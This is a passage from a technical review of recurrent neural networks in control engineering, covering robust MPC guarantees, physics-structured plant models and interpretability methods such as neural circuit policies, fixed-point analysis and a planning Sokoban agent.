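Ravasio and colleagues compared simple feedback without MPC to MPCs that look 3 and 10 steps ahead. For each target pH, they calculated the starting pH values from which each controller could reach that target without breaking a limit. Simple feedback had the smallest range, and the range grew considerably with the MPC's horizon. This is because the system must start inside the safe set under simple feedback, but under MPC it only has to reach the set by the end of the plan.

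They then gave the 10-step MPC a series of target changes. The pH followed the targets, and both the pH and the alkaline flow stayed within their limits and inside the computed tubes. Computing each plan took an average of 0.34 seconds of the 15 seconds available.

This test included some real mismatch, because the MPC planned with the RNN while the simulator stood in for the plant. The theorem covers the test only if the mismatch was within the disturbance ellipsoid, but the paper gives figures only for the noise, not for the ellipsoid's size or the RNN's accuracy. The pH stayed inside the tube, which is encouraging, but this is evidence from one simulation. The paper leaves to future work how to find the disturbance set from recorded inputs and outputs alone, which are usually all an engineer has with a learned model.

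### A recurrent network at the steering wheel

When the network is the controller, the engineer knows its weights exactly, so the uncertainty is in the plant's equations. An early example is *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification* by Quan, Kim and Chung (2023). Their RNN sets a car's steering angle from its heading error and its distance from the lane centre at a point ahead. They trained it to imitate an MPC that knew the car's future speed, which is easy to arrange with recorded data but impossible on the road.

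The car's response to steering depends on its speed, which varied from 70 to 100 km/h in the training data. To cover this variation, Quan and colleagues describe everything that is uncertain or nonlinear by quadratic inequalities. For a tanh unit with input p and output q, the inequality is

q(p − q) ≥ 0

The output of a tanh unit has the same sign as its input and is no larger in magnitude, which can be written as an inequality. A similar inequality limits the effect of the speed error. A linear matrix inequality (LMI) then tests whether the loop is stable for every function and every speed that satisfy these inequalities. If it is, the loop with the actual tanh units is also stable.

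These inequalities hold separately at each time step. An integral quadratic constraint is more general, because it only requires a sum over time to stay non-negative. For example, a one-step delay outputs the input it received at the previous step. Its output can be large when its current input is zero, so an inequality like the one for tanh does not hold at every step. But if the delay starts empty, the running sum of p² − q², where p is the input and q is the output, never falls below zero, because every nonzero output repeats an earlier input. An engineer can describe delays, slow actuators and other systems with memory this way and include them in the same kind of LMI.

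Quan and colleagues tested their controller in simulation, on roads and speeds that were not in the training data. It steered slightly differently from the MPC. With a small added disturbance, the car's distance from the lane centre stayed within a bound that they calculated from the road's curvature during the run.

No network can satisfy the proof's stability condition as printed. The condition also covers the effect of a bend, which pushes even a perfectly centred car off the centre line, but it has no allowance for the size of that effect. It makes sense for a straight road. A second condition, which gives the bound on the distance, does allow for curvature. The car model assumes that the tyres do not slip, so the guarantee does not cover an icy road. Quan and colleagues do not report the network's size or the speed error that the proof allows.

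### Networks that cannot become unstable

Quan and colleagues trained their network first and checked stability afterwards. If the check had failed, they would have had to train again. With a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which Revay, Wang and Manchester developed, training cannot produce an unstable network. According to *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), it has the form

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B₁ w(k) + B₂ u(k) + b_x

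w(k) = σ(D₁₁ w(k) + C₁ x(k) + D₁₂ u(k) + b_v)

Its output is a weighted sum of x, w and u plus a constant. The vector w appears on both sides of its equation, so the computer has to find the value at which the two sides are equal. This gives the network its name and lets it include ordinary feedforward and recurrent networks as special cases.

A network can be built so that it is stable whatever values training produces. For example, the one-weight model x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k) is stable if a lies between −1 and 1. If we train a number θ and set a = tanh(θ), a always stays in that range, so ordinary training software works without a stability penalty or a final stability check. A REN does the same with matrices, using a formula that turns any free parameters into weights that satisfy a stability condition.

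This makes the network stable, but not the loop around it, as the tank with the sticky valve showed. RENs also let a designer set a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the network can magnify a change in its input and so helps keep the loop stable. Suppose a controller receives only the difference between measured and predicted output. If it magnifies a change by at most a factor of 2, and the model error feeds back at most 0.4 of the result, every change shrinks to at most 0.8 of its size on each trip round the loop. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses a REN in a flight controller and describes such bounds as essential for stability when the model and the aircraft differ. The designer still needs a figure for the model error, which is 0.4 in this example.

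*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats the difference between the network's output and the MPC's as an input disturbance, and designs the MPC to tolerate disturbances of that size. If the network's error stays within the bound along the plant's path, the network inherits the MPC's guarantees of stability and constraint satisfaction. With random disturbances, the guarantee holds with a stated probability. This improves on the lane-keeping work, which did not prove how closely the RNN followed its MPC. However, the margin for imitation error does not cover errors in the MPC's model, which need a separate margin.

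### Finding the bound, and keeping it

Some bounds are easy to justify, such as the speed range of a car with a limiter or the maximum flow of a pump. The error of a trained RNN has no such natural limit. An engineer can estimate a bound by comparing the RNN's predictions with recorded data, taking the largest error and adding a safety margin. With independent test runs, the scenario approach can also limit the probability that a new run exceeds the error bound. Both results apply only to operation like that in the recordings, and a new controller may move the plant into conditions they don't cover.

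An error bound that is correct at first may become wrong as the plant changes. Suppose the drain of the two-metre tank becomes 10 per cent clogged. At a level of 1.2 m, the outflow falls by about 0.35 litres a second, so each ten-second step adds 3.5 mm to the model's error. If the loop multiplies the existing gap by 0.98 at each step, the error accumulates to 17.5 cm, which is still within the 20 cm between the predicted limit of 1.8 m and the rim. With a 20 per cent clog, the gap could reach 35 cm, and the guarantee against overflow would no longer hold. A factor of 0.75 would keep the gap below 3 cm even with the 20 per cent clog.

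An integrator could bring the level back to its target after such a change, but it would not restore the proof. The disturbance set has to be large enough from the start to include the ageing expected before the next service. The controller can compare each measurement with the latest prediction. If the error exceeds the assumed bound, the proof no longer applies, and the controller can hand over to a backup. Small errors are weaker evidence that the proof still applies, since the plant may not yet have entered the region where the model is wrong. After retraining the RNN, the engineer has to recalculate the ellipsoids and tightened limits.

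### Several controllers and the price of caution

Large plants need additional margins if each part has its own controller. In the decentralised design by Ravasio and colleagues, engineers can trust the margin for neighbouring controllers because it is a bound based on the limits of the pumps, not on the training data.

The test plant was again a simulation of four tanks and two pumps. The two controllers had to keep the levels in the lower tanks between 0 and 1.3 m. They used an RNN model with 16 states and a fit of 90.1 per cent, and planned 25 steps ahead, with each step lasting 25 seconds. Over 300 steps, the decentralised design's total cost was 113.2, which was 7.9 per cent higher than the 104.9 for a single MPC that controlled both pumps without safety margins. The pumps never used their full permitted range, because the plans reserved part of it for corrections.

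A loss of 7.9 per cent may be acceptable for a plant whose controllers cannot share all their data. But this figure combines the effects of separate planning and of the margins, and it includes no margin for the RNN's own error. Adding one would probably increase the loss, especially in plants that earn the most when they run close to a limit.

The two-pump example also gives little evidence of how the method would work in a large plant. Each controller's margin adds up the worst effects of all its neighbours, so it can grow with their number. In a plant with many strongly connected units, these margins could use up the permitted range and leave no room for model error. If an engineer splits one central RNN by the paper's procedure, every local controller still predicts with all of the central RNN's states and saves computation only by choosing fewer inputs. The design also requires a final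 stability check on the whole plant at once.

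## A chemical plant modelled with physical structure built in

In the decentralised design for two pumps, every local controller had to use all the states of one central RNN to make predictions, because no part of the network corresponded to a particular tank. An engineer who knows how a plant is connected can instead build a network whose parts match those of the plant. Bonassi and colleagues did this for a simulated chemical plant to show how to make a network agree with known physics. They argue that this agreement is most of what interpretability requires in engineering.

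### Three vessels and three networks

The plant has two reactors and a separator. Each reactor receives heat and a feed of raw material A. Some of A turns into the product B, and some of B then turns into an unwanted side product C. Reactor 1 drains into reactor 2, and reactor 2 into the separator. Heating the separator produces a distillate. Part of it leaves as the final product, and the rest is recycled to reactor 1.

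A controller can set six inputs: the two feeds, the recycle flow and the heat to each vessel. The plant has twelve states: the level, the temperature and the concentrations of A and B in each vessel. The concentration of C is not a separate state because the three concentrations are fractions that add up to 1.

Sbardi, in *Development of a unitary approach for physics-based learning and decentralized control*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, gives the plant's equations. The level H₁ in reactor 1 follows

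dH₁/dt = (feed + recycle − outflow) / (density × area)

and the outflow is proportional to H₁. The level in reactor 2 does not appear. In general, each vessel responds only to its own inputs and to what flows into it.

Bonassi and colleagues copied this pattern with three LSTMs of ten units each, one per vessel. The network for reactor 1 receives that reactor's feed and heat, plus the four outputs of the separator's network. In the same way, the network for reactor 2 receives the outputs of reactor 1's network, and the separator's network receives the outputs of reactor 2's network.

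They also built in two facts about concentrations. A concentration lies between 0 and 1, so the outputs for A and B pass through a sigmoid, which keeps each of them in that range. A and B together cannot exceed 1, so the training loss contains a penalty:

L = Σ [mean squared error + 0.05 · max(x_A + x_B − 1, 0)]

where x_A and x_B are the predicted concentrations and the sum runs over the vessels. The three networks train together on this loss.

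The wiring omits one physical connection, the recycle flow into reactor 1. Bonassi and colleagues group this flow with the separator's inputs, and by their equations the network for reactor 1 does not receive it. The network has to estimate the flow from the separator's predicted state. In Sbardi's version of the plant, the recycle can reach 75 kg a second and the fresh feed to reactor 1 can reach 10, so the recycle may be by far the largest flow into the reactor.

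### Results against a black box

The data came from a simulator with randomly changing inputs, sampled every 0.1 seconds. Bonassi and colleagues used 100 sequences for training, 36 for validation and one for testing, each 1,000 steps long, and ignored the first 100 steps of each. For comparison they trained a black-box LSTM with three stacked layers of ten units on the same data for the same 1,000 epochs. The fit on the test sequence, in per cent, changed as follows from the black box to the physics-based model:

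| | Level | Concentration of A | Concentration of B | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor 1 | 75.15 → 93.86 | 54.84 → 83.53 | 53.90 → 83.19 | 31.58 → 69.85 |
| Reactor 2 | 67.72 → 95.16 | 66.83 → 87.74 | 64.36 → 81.49 | 54.53 → 70.14 |
| Separator | 89.03 → 85.28 | 79.71 → 85.77 | 71.16 → 79.63 | 41.40 → 67.63 |

The reported overall fit is 62.52 per cent for the black-box model and 82.67 per cent for the physics-based model, so the remaining error fell by more than half. (The twelve physics-based figures average 81.94, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.) Temperature predictions improved most but are still the least accurate. Only the separator level predictions got worse.

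The sampling time may explain that exception. Sbardi points out that a sparse wiring can be exact in continuous time but only approximate in a model that advances in steps, because an influence can pass through several vessels within one step. With the parameters in the thesis, increasing the feed to reactor 2 by 1 kg a second raises the level there by 17 cm and the separator level by 9 cm within one step of 0.1 seconds. The separator's network doesn't receive the feed to reactor 2, and it receives the new reactor level only at the next step. The black box receives all six inputs at once. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the separator level would rise only 8 per cent as much as the reactor level in the first step, and the wiring would be nearly exact. But an MPC would then need ten times as many steps to predict equally far ahead.

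### How much of the gain comes from physics

The gain on eleven of twelve outputs is probably not due to chance, even though the comparison used only one test sequence and one network of each kind. The cause is harder to identify because the two designs differ in wiring, depth, output functions and loss.

Depth alone could make a large difference. In a standard stacked LSTM, all outputs are weighted sums of the last layer's hidden values. The black box here computes twelve predictions from ten such values, so its predictions can vary in only ten independent ways. Each physics-based network has ten values for four predictions. A black box with a single layer of thirty units would have avoided this limit and been a useful control. Another would have been three LSTMs connected in the wrong order, to test whether the correct order matters or any division into three would work as well.

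The black box has about 15 per cent more weights than the three small networks together, so it did not have too few. It may have needed more training, since Bonassi and colleagues report that the physics-based model converged faster, and both models were trained for the same number of epochs.

The simulated plant also has an oddly low liquid density. Sbardi lists it as 0.15 kg per cubic metre, about an eighth of the density of air. This gives the reactor levels a time constant of 0.18 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for a liquid as dense as water. The benchmark is a reasonable test of whether a network can learn a nonlinear system with a recycle loop, but it shows little about the conditions in a working plant.

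Bonassi and colleagues also assume that sensors measure all twelve states. Levels and temperatures are easy to measure, but composition analysers often take minutes per sample, and training this model requires measurements of six concentrations every tenth of a second.

### Discouraging impossible concentrations, or excluding them

The penalty makes impossible concentrations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the network predicts 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. The sigmoids allow both values because they are between 0 and 1, but the concentration of C would have to be −0.2. During training this adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the loss, as much as an error of 0.1 in a single concentration. Training may still produce such predictions if they allow a better fit elsewhere. The penalty applies only during training, so an MPC could later plan with these predictions.

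A larger weight on the penalty would reduce the violations but could also reduce accuracy. Bonassi and colleagues note that finding the right balance usually takes trial and error.

A three-way softmax output would exclude impossible concentrations altogether. For each vessel, the network would produce three unrestricted numbers a, b and c, and the concentration of A would be

x_A = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ)

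with e^b and e^c on top for B and C. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = −1, the concentrations are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. They are positive and add up to 1 whatever the inputs and weights, so this part of the model needs no penalty and no verification.

Neither design conserves mass from one vessel to the next. Each network predicts the level in its own vessel, so the liquid leaving reactor 1 in the model need not match the liquid entering reactor 2. To guarantee a match, a network would have to predict that flow once, and the model would have to use the prediction in both reactors' level equations.

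### Other ways to build physics in

When sensors measure all the states, a network can learn how much each one changes in a step instead of its next value. Bonassi and colleagues cite a mechanical system whose states were angles and angular speeds. If a rough physical model already exists, the network can learn just the residual, which is the model's error. In the first tank example, the mass balance predicted that the water would rise by 6.5 cm, but it rose by 5 cm. The network would learn the 1.5 cm difference, which corresponds to 1.5 litres a second that the balance does not account for. An engineer could then look for a leak or a valve that does not open fully.

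A network can also supply unknown parameters to equations that engineers trust. In the chemical plant, it could predict the rate at which A turns into B, and the mass and energy balances would use that rate to calculate how the plant behaves. Engineers could plot the rate against temperature and compare it with laboratory values. A good fit to the training data does not prove that the rate is right, because training may adjust the rate to compensate if the equations ignore heat lost through the reactor wall.

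Some laws concern the order of the outputs. Bonassi and colleagues describe an LSTM that predicts the temperature of a lake at different depths and whose structure ensures that deeper water is never warmer. They suggest the same for the trays of a distillation column. One simple way to enforce such an order is to predict the top value and then a series of drops that cannot be negative. The order must hold wherever the model is used. Under ice, for example, a lake is usually warmer at the bottom than at the top, and this network could not predict that however much winter data it was trained on.

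These methods make different parts of a model readable:

| Method | What an engineer can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| One network per vessel | Which vessel a prediction belongs to and what can influence it | The units inside each network |
| State increments | The predicted rate of change of each measured quantity | Why the rate has that value |
| Residual | How much the physical model needs correcting, and when | The cause of the correction |
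| Learned parameters | A physical coefficient under given conditions | How the network arrives at it, and whether it hides another error |
| Monotone or conserved outputs | A law that holds for every prediction | Whatever the law leaves open |
| Penalty in the loss | How often test predictions break the law | Whether other inputs would break it |
| Past measurements as the state (NNARX) | Every number in the state | The function that turns them into a prediction |

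Bonassi and colleagues point out that penalising a network for instability is also a way of building in physical knowledge, namely that the plant itself is stable.

### Structure together with a stability guarantee

In *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (March 2026), Ravasio, Sbardi and colleagues made stability a hard constraint on training instead of a penalty. Their networks have the form of a recurrent equilibrium network, but most of the weights are fixed before training, as in an echo state network. Training only has to learn the output weights, which is a convex problem with no poor local solutions to get stuck in. Where parts of the plant are not connected, the corresponding block of output weights is fixed at zero. Incremental input-to-state stability (δISS) is imposed as a linear matrix inequality (LMI), so any weights the solver finds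 give a network with this property.

The method can impose δISS on each submodel or on the whole model. The choice matters for a plant with recycle, because three stable submodels connected in a loop can form an unstable model, just as a stable tank and its controller formed an unstable loop when the valve responded late. However, the condition for the whole model involves all the submodels at once, so it has to be solved centrally. Without that condition, each submodel can be trained separately in its own part of the plant, with data exchanged only between neighbours.

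Ravasio and colleagues modelled the two reactors and the separator again, this time with measurement noise. They used 8,000 steps for training and 4,000 each for validation and testing. The submodel for reactor 1 also receives the separator's inputs, so its inputs include the recycle flow, which the 2022 design left out. The model does not prevent the predicted concentrations of A and B from adding up to more than 1.

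Training the model with ordinary least squares gave an average fit of 84.03 per cent, and set-membership learning gave 85.17 per cent. Set-membership learning assumes a known limit on the noise, works out which weights are consistent with the data, and picks the best of a random sample from that set. Three GRUs of 32 units each, wired according to the 2022 method, reached 75.44 per cent.

The separator level was again a weak point, with fits of 66.72, 65.34 and 25.89 per cent respectively. This output accounts for about 40 per cent of the least-squares model's lead over the GRUs. Training took 0.2 seconds per submodel for least squares and 13 seconds for set-membership, against about 30 minutes for the GRUs. An engineer could retrain either of the faster models after every maintenance stop, although a safety case would still require new tests each time.

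A second structured model covered a simulated irrigation network of 15 pools, in which water takes 16 minutes to travel from one pool to the next. The average fit was 85.60 per cent with least squares and 85.90 per cent with set-membership. Ravasio and colleagues say numerical problems would have prevented them from training an equally large model centrally.

A separate test of the stability guarantee used a pH reactor with one input and one output. The δISS network achieved a fit of 92.1 per cent on the test data, slightly below the 93.5 per cent of a GRU and the 93.9 per cent of an LSTM, both trained for δISS by the older penalty method. It trained in 1.1 seconds, compared with 50 minutes for the GRU and 75 minutes for the LSTM.

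As described, none of the three experiments combines physical structure with the δISS constraint. The structured models were not constrained to be δISS, and there was no plant structure for the δISS model to reflect. The paper proves that one network can have both features, but it gives no figure for how much accuracy is lost by combining them.

Tube-based MPC, a robust control method, needs a bound on the model's error. Set-membership learning could be used to compute one from the set of weights consistent with the data. The bound depends on the assumed noise limit and on whether this type of network can represent the plant.

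The physical structure makes the model only modestly easier to interpret. An engineer can tell which vessel a hidden state belongs to, but not what it represents. The three submodels have 12, 22 and 21 hidden states, while each vessel has four physical states.

### Structure on a real plant

In all of these experiments, the simulator supplied the data and the engineer copied the network's structure from the simulator's equations, so the physical knowledge had to be correct. On a real plant, the drawings may be out of date. If a worn valve lets liquid pass between two vessels that the drawings show as separate, a black-box network can learn the connection but a structured network cannot.

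District heating would be a good test of how much this matters. These systems pump hot water from a heating station to buildings and return it cooler, and operators typically record a lot of data. A full physical model needs the length, diameter and friction of every pipe. *Physics-informed Neural Network Modelling and Predictive Control of District Heating Systems* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini, 2023) avoids needing these details by assigning one RNN to each section of the heating network, such as a building and its supply pipes, and connecting the RNNs in the same way as the pipes.

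Some relations need no learning. The water leaving a building is cooler than the water entering it by

power drawn / (flow × specific heat of water)

so a building that draws 100 kW from a flow of 0.6 kg a second cools the water by about 40 degrees. The slow part is the journey through the pipes, where water arrives late and loses heat on the way. That is what the RNNs have to capture, because the controller must deliver water above a minimum temperature to every building.

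Boca de Giuli and colleagues report faster training and better accuracy than with a standard RNN, and less computation for an MPC that plans several hours ahead. But they too tested on a simulator, in their case of AROMA, a published benchmark network. Experimental work exists for learned parameters. Bonassi and colleagues cite a 2011 study of polystyrene reactors by Hosen and colleagues, whose title describes it as an experimental investigation. That study is less relevant to building physical structure into a network's wiring, because its network supplied reaction parameters to a physical model.

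### Is agreement with physics an explanation?

Physical consistency arguably does not make a network interpretable. Even if the network never predicts a negative concentration, an engineer still cannot tell why it predicts that reactor 1 will warm by 3 degrees, or trace that prediction to a cause among the ten LSTM units. The network is also consistent only with the laws that someone built into it. The 2022 model could still predict that more heating cools the reactor.

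Process engineers rarely need to know what a hidden unit does. They need to know whether to trust a prediction and where to look when it is wrong. A model with the plant's structure built in helps with both because, unlike a stacked LSTM, it can be tested one submodel at a time. Sbardi describes testing a submodel with either its neighbours' measured outputs or their predicted ones. If the separator's submodel does well with measurements from reactor 2 but badly with predictions, the fault probably lies upstream or in too long a sampling time.

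The reply is convincing for finding faults, but less so for an operator who has to decide within a minute whether to override the controller and would want to know why it predicts a temperature rise. A model that learns only the reaction rates can provide that explanation. For example, reactor 1 might be at 313 K and a level of 10 m, with 60 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 10 kW of heating. With the true rates, Sbardi's energy balance then attributes about 0.04 degrees a second to the reactions and 0.09 to the heater, plus a contribution from the incoming liquid. The only learned parts are two curves that a chemist can check in a laboratory.

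The objection therefore applies more to the three LSTMs than to physics-based models in general. But to build the model that explains more, someone has to write the balances for the whole plant, and avoiding that work was a main reason for using a network.

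## A small steering network whose units can be examined

A model that respects physical laws can still have hidden units that nobody can interpret. Another approach is to make the recurrent part of a network small enough for a person to examine every unit. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, did this for a network that steers a car. They call their network a neural circuit policy (NCP), using the machine learning term "policy" for a rule that turns observations into actions.

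### Nineteen neurons and 253 synapses

The NCP receives camera images. A convolutional network, a feedforward type designed for images, reduces each image to 32 numbers, called features. A recurrent network of 19 neurons turns the features into a steering command through 253 connections, which the researchers call synapses. If every neuron received every feature and the output of every neuron, there would be 969 connections.

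The wiring imitates the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*. Signals pass from sensory neurons, which hold the features, through interneurons and command neurons to motor neurons. Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, the doctoral thesis behind this work, gives the procedure:

1. Each sensory neuron connects to a fixed number of interneurons chosen at random. A coin toss decides whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target.
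2. Any interneuron still without an input receives as many synapses as interneurons have on average.
3. Further steps connect the interneurons to the command neurons, the command neurons to one another, and the command neurons to the motor neurons.

Much of the steering network's wiring is random, so each neuron's function has to be discovered after training. The designers of an earlier network in the same thesis, a 39-neuron controller that parks a robot, wired each pathway for a purpose and so knew every neuron's function before training.

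The whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters, according to *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from IST Austria, one of the institutes involved. The synapses and neurons account for only about 1,100 of these, counting four per synapse and three per neuron. Nearly all the rest belong to the convolutional network, which is as hard to interpret as any other. An engineer who understood all 19 neurons would know how the convolutional network's features affect the steering, but not why a patch of wet road produced those features.

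### A neuron whose speed depends on its input

Each neuron follows a differential equation in continuous time. A reader's notes on the paper, also titled *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, give it for a neuron i with one synapse from neuron j:

dx_i/dt = −(1/τ + (w/C) σ(x_j)) x_i + x_leak/τ + (w/C) σ(x_j) E

σ(x_j) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(x_j − μ)))

Here x_i is the state of neuron i, τ is its time constant at rest, and x_leak is its resting value. C is the neuron's capacitance, which slows its response. The synapse from neuron j has strength w and pulls neuron i towards the value E. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as neuron j becomes more active, where γ sets how steep the rise is and μ sets the level of activity around which it occurs.

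With τ = 1 second, x_leak = 0, E = 1 and w/C = 4 per second, x_i returns to 0 with a time constant of 1 second while neuron j is silent. When j is fully active, x_i moves towards 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, and its time constant falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 seconds. The input therefore changes both the value x_i approaches and how fast x_i approaches it. Hasani calls such units liquid time-constant neurons.

The neuron's target is always a weighted average of x_leak and E, which keeps its state within known limits. As with a GRU, this bound does not make the network δISS.

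### Steering through noisy images

The researchers trained the NCP on many hours of human driving around Boston and tested it on a real car. They compared it with a purely convolutional network, an LSTM and a continuous-time RNN, which is a simpler network that also follows differential equations. Yuan (2020) reported for the news site Synced that the complete NCP system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional one.

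The LSTM was the most accurate of the networks on recorded driving. Lechner and colleagues report that it failed to drive properly, while the NCP coped well, when the networks drove the car themselves and the researchers added noise with variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the camera images. When a network drives the car, its steering errors change what the camera sees next, which does not happen with recorded data.

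Hasani suggests that the LSTM failed because its gates are good at preserving old information. Drivers do not need images from more than a few seconds ago to stay in lane, so an LSTM that retains this information may learn accidental links between distant moments in the training data. This is plausible, but the two networks also differ in size, wiring and neuron equation, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

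Testing at three noise levels also does not establish robustness in the Milan group's sense, because it samples the network's behaviour and gives no bound. The lane-keeping controller of Quan and colleagues had a stability proof, but it received the car's lane position directly rather than finding the lane in an image.

Hasani's parking controller still parked acceptably when the noise was as large as the output signal, but its output shifted in time, which suggests that filtering noise with slow neurons can delay the output. In a control loop, such a delay can be as harmful as the tank's sticky valve.

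### What the neurons appeared to do

Lechner and colleagues plotted each neuron's output and time constant as the car drove. They concluded that they could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that the network attended to the roadside and the horizon. They also plotted 64 LSTM cells and 13 NCP cells against the steering command to compare how concisely the two networks represent the task.

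Hasani defines interpretability broadly, to include causality, fairness, robustness, reliability, usability and trust. Under this definition, showing that a network is robust to noise makes it more interpretable, even if nobody can say what any neuron does.

*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) examined NCP neurons more closely by relating their responses to the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error, two quantities that control engineers already use for lane keeping. One neuron provided finer control when the car was to the right of the centre. The researchers also removed neurons according to how they had interpreted them and recorded how the car then drove, which is a stronger test than only watching the neurons.

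Among other follow-ups, *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) tested NCPs first in a driving simulator and then on recordings of real driving. *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) addressed the computing time needed to solve the neurons' differential equations numerically. In a thesis on reinforcement learning, Stanusoiu (2025) used both the original and closed-form versions to summarise past observations when a controller cannot measure the full state. Clement (2025) still lists noise as a challenge for steering controllers that rely on a colour camera alone, and investigates whether adding depth images helps. An independent repeat of the 2020 noise comparison on a real car would be more informative about the original claim than any of these studies.

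### Finding where the hidden state settles

Inspecting units one by one becomes impractical in larger networks, and it can miss what the units do together. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, treat the hidden state as a point that moves and look for places where it stops or nearly stops. For a network in discrete time, the method works as follows:

1. Hold the input u constant.
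2. Starting from many hidden states, search for states x that minimise ‖f(x, u) − x‖². Where this is zero, the next state equals the present one, and x is a fixed point. Where it is small, x is a slow point.
3. Linearise the network around each point. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are the factors by which small deviations in particular directions grow or shrink at each step.

To see what this can reveal, take the earlier single unit with weight 1.5, now called a, and add a second unit b. The input u is positive when a valve opens and negative when it closes:

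a(k+1) = tanh(1.5 a(k) + u(k))

b(k+1) = tanh(0.5 b(k) + 0.5 a(k))

With u = 0 there are three fixed points:

| Fixed point (a, b) | Eigenvalues | What happens to a small deviation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 and 0.5 | Grows by half per step in one direction and halves in another |
| (0.86, 0.63) | 0.39 and 0.30 | Disappears within a few steps |
| (−0.86, −0.63) | 0.39 and 0.30 | Disappears within a few steps |

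The network is a one-bit memory. It rests at one of the two outer points, and the middle point marks the border between them. To move the network from the negative point to the positive one in a single step, the input has to exceed 1.5 × 0.86 ≈ 1.29. An engineer can test this threshold, since a one-step input of 1.5 switches the network and an input of 1.2 does not.

The journal version, *Opening the black box* (2013), applies the method to three larger trained networks. One stores three bits, another generates sine waves, and the last averages two successive inputs. In every case, Sussillo and Barak could infer the mechanism from the fixed and slow points and the linearised behaviour around them.

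The method works best when the input stays constant long enough for the state to approach a fixed point. If a controller's inputs change sharply at every step, its state may never come near one. The linear description is also valid only close to a fixed point, and a numerical search can miss some of these points.

A δISS network has only one fixed point for each constant input, so the useful information is in the eigenvalues. In the two-metre tank, a small deviation from 1.2 m fades with a time constant of about 11 minutes. With ten-second steps, a good model should therefore have an eigenvalue near 0.985. If the model's largest eigenvalue is 0.9, its deviations fade with a time constant of only about a minute and a half, and an engineer can expect poor long-range predictions.

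### Replacing the hidden state with a table

A recurrent policy may distinguish only a few situations even though its hidden state is a list of continuous numbers. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul and colleagues (2018) try to recover those situations as a Moore machine, a finite-state machine with one action for each state and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and observation.

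Researchers first run the trained policy and record its observations and hidden states. They then train two small networks, one for the observations and one for the hidden states, to compress each record into a short code of −1s, 0s and 1s and reconstruct the record from that code. When they insert these networks into the policy, all information about the past has to pass through the code, so the policy has only finitely many memory states. The new policy often performs very close to the original straight after the insertion. If it doesn't, it can be trained further to imitate the original, as *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) describes.

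For the two-unit network, we could call an input "sharp" if its size is at least 1.5 and treat every smaller input as zero. The table is then short:

| Present state | Sharp opening | No sharp movement | Sharp closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last opened | Last opened | Last opened | Last closed |
| Last closed | Last opened | Last closed | Last closed |

The table is easy to read but not quite correct. It predicts no change after two successive inputs of 1.2. In fact, these inputs take a from −0.86 to −0.09 and then to 0.79, which switches the network. An engineer who tested only single movements would miss this error.

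Extraction works best for policies with few actions and few relevant memories. Because a Moore machine has one action per state, a controller with 100 different valve settings needs at least 100 states. The table also has no reliable entry for combinations that never occurred in the recorded runs.

A finite table is much easier to verify than an RNN. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses the same technique to extract controllers that a program can check against formal rules about sequences of events. With a three-entry code, such a controller has at most 27 memory states. If engineers keep the RNN in the plant instead of installing the extracted controller, the check applies only to the extent that the RNN behaves like the extracted controller.

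### A recurrent network that plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a much larger recurrent policy that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over two billion moves, without being given a model of the game.

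It has three convolutional LSTM layers with 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square of the grid. On a 10-by-10 board, this makes 9,600 hidden numbers, about 500 times the number of neurons in the NCP. The channels make the analysis manageable, because the same weights apply at every square and one label can describe a hundred numbers.

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many store planned moves. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means the network will push a box to the right when it reaches that square. They classed 59 channels as parts of the plan and 16 as representing the next action or the positions of objects. They could not label the remaining 21.

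They also described how the plan develops. Some weights start path segments at the boxes and the targets, and others extend these segments square by square until they meet. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

To test the labels, the researchers erased what channels remembered from the previous step but let the network recompute their values from the current image. Erasing the memory of the 59 plan channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing that of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 plan channels chosen at random.

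In a further test, they changed channel values to make the network choose a different move, using 10,000 recorded moves:

| What the researchers changed | Success in producing the intended move |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels | 98.9 to 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Directions found by a probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Directions found by a probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

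A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict future moves from the hidden state. The earlier probes also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, which may explain their lower scores. The agent-movement channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, but the test included moves where the player was pushing one.

The researchers also used other interventions to check the planning mechanism. When they forced the values at certain wall squares to be positive, the network failed to abandon a blocked route and planned a path through the wall. Strengthening the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a puzzle on a 40 by 40 board, far larger than any in training. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

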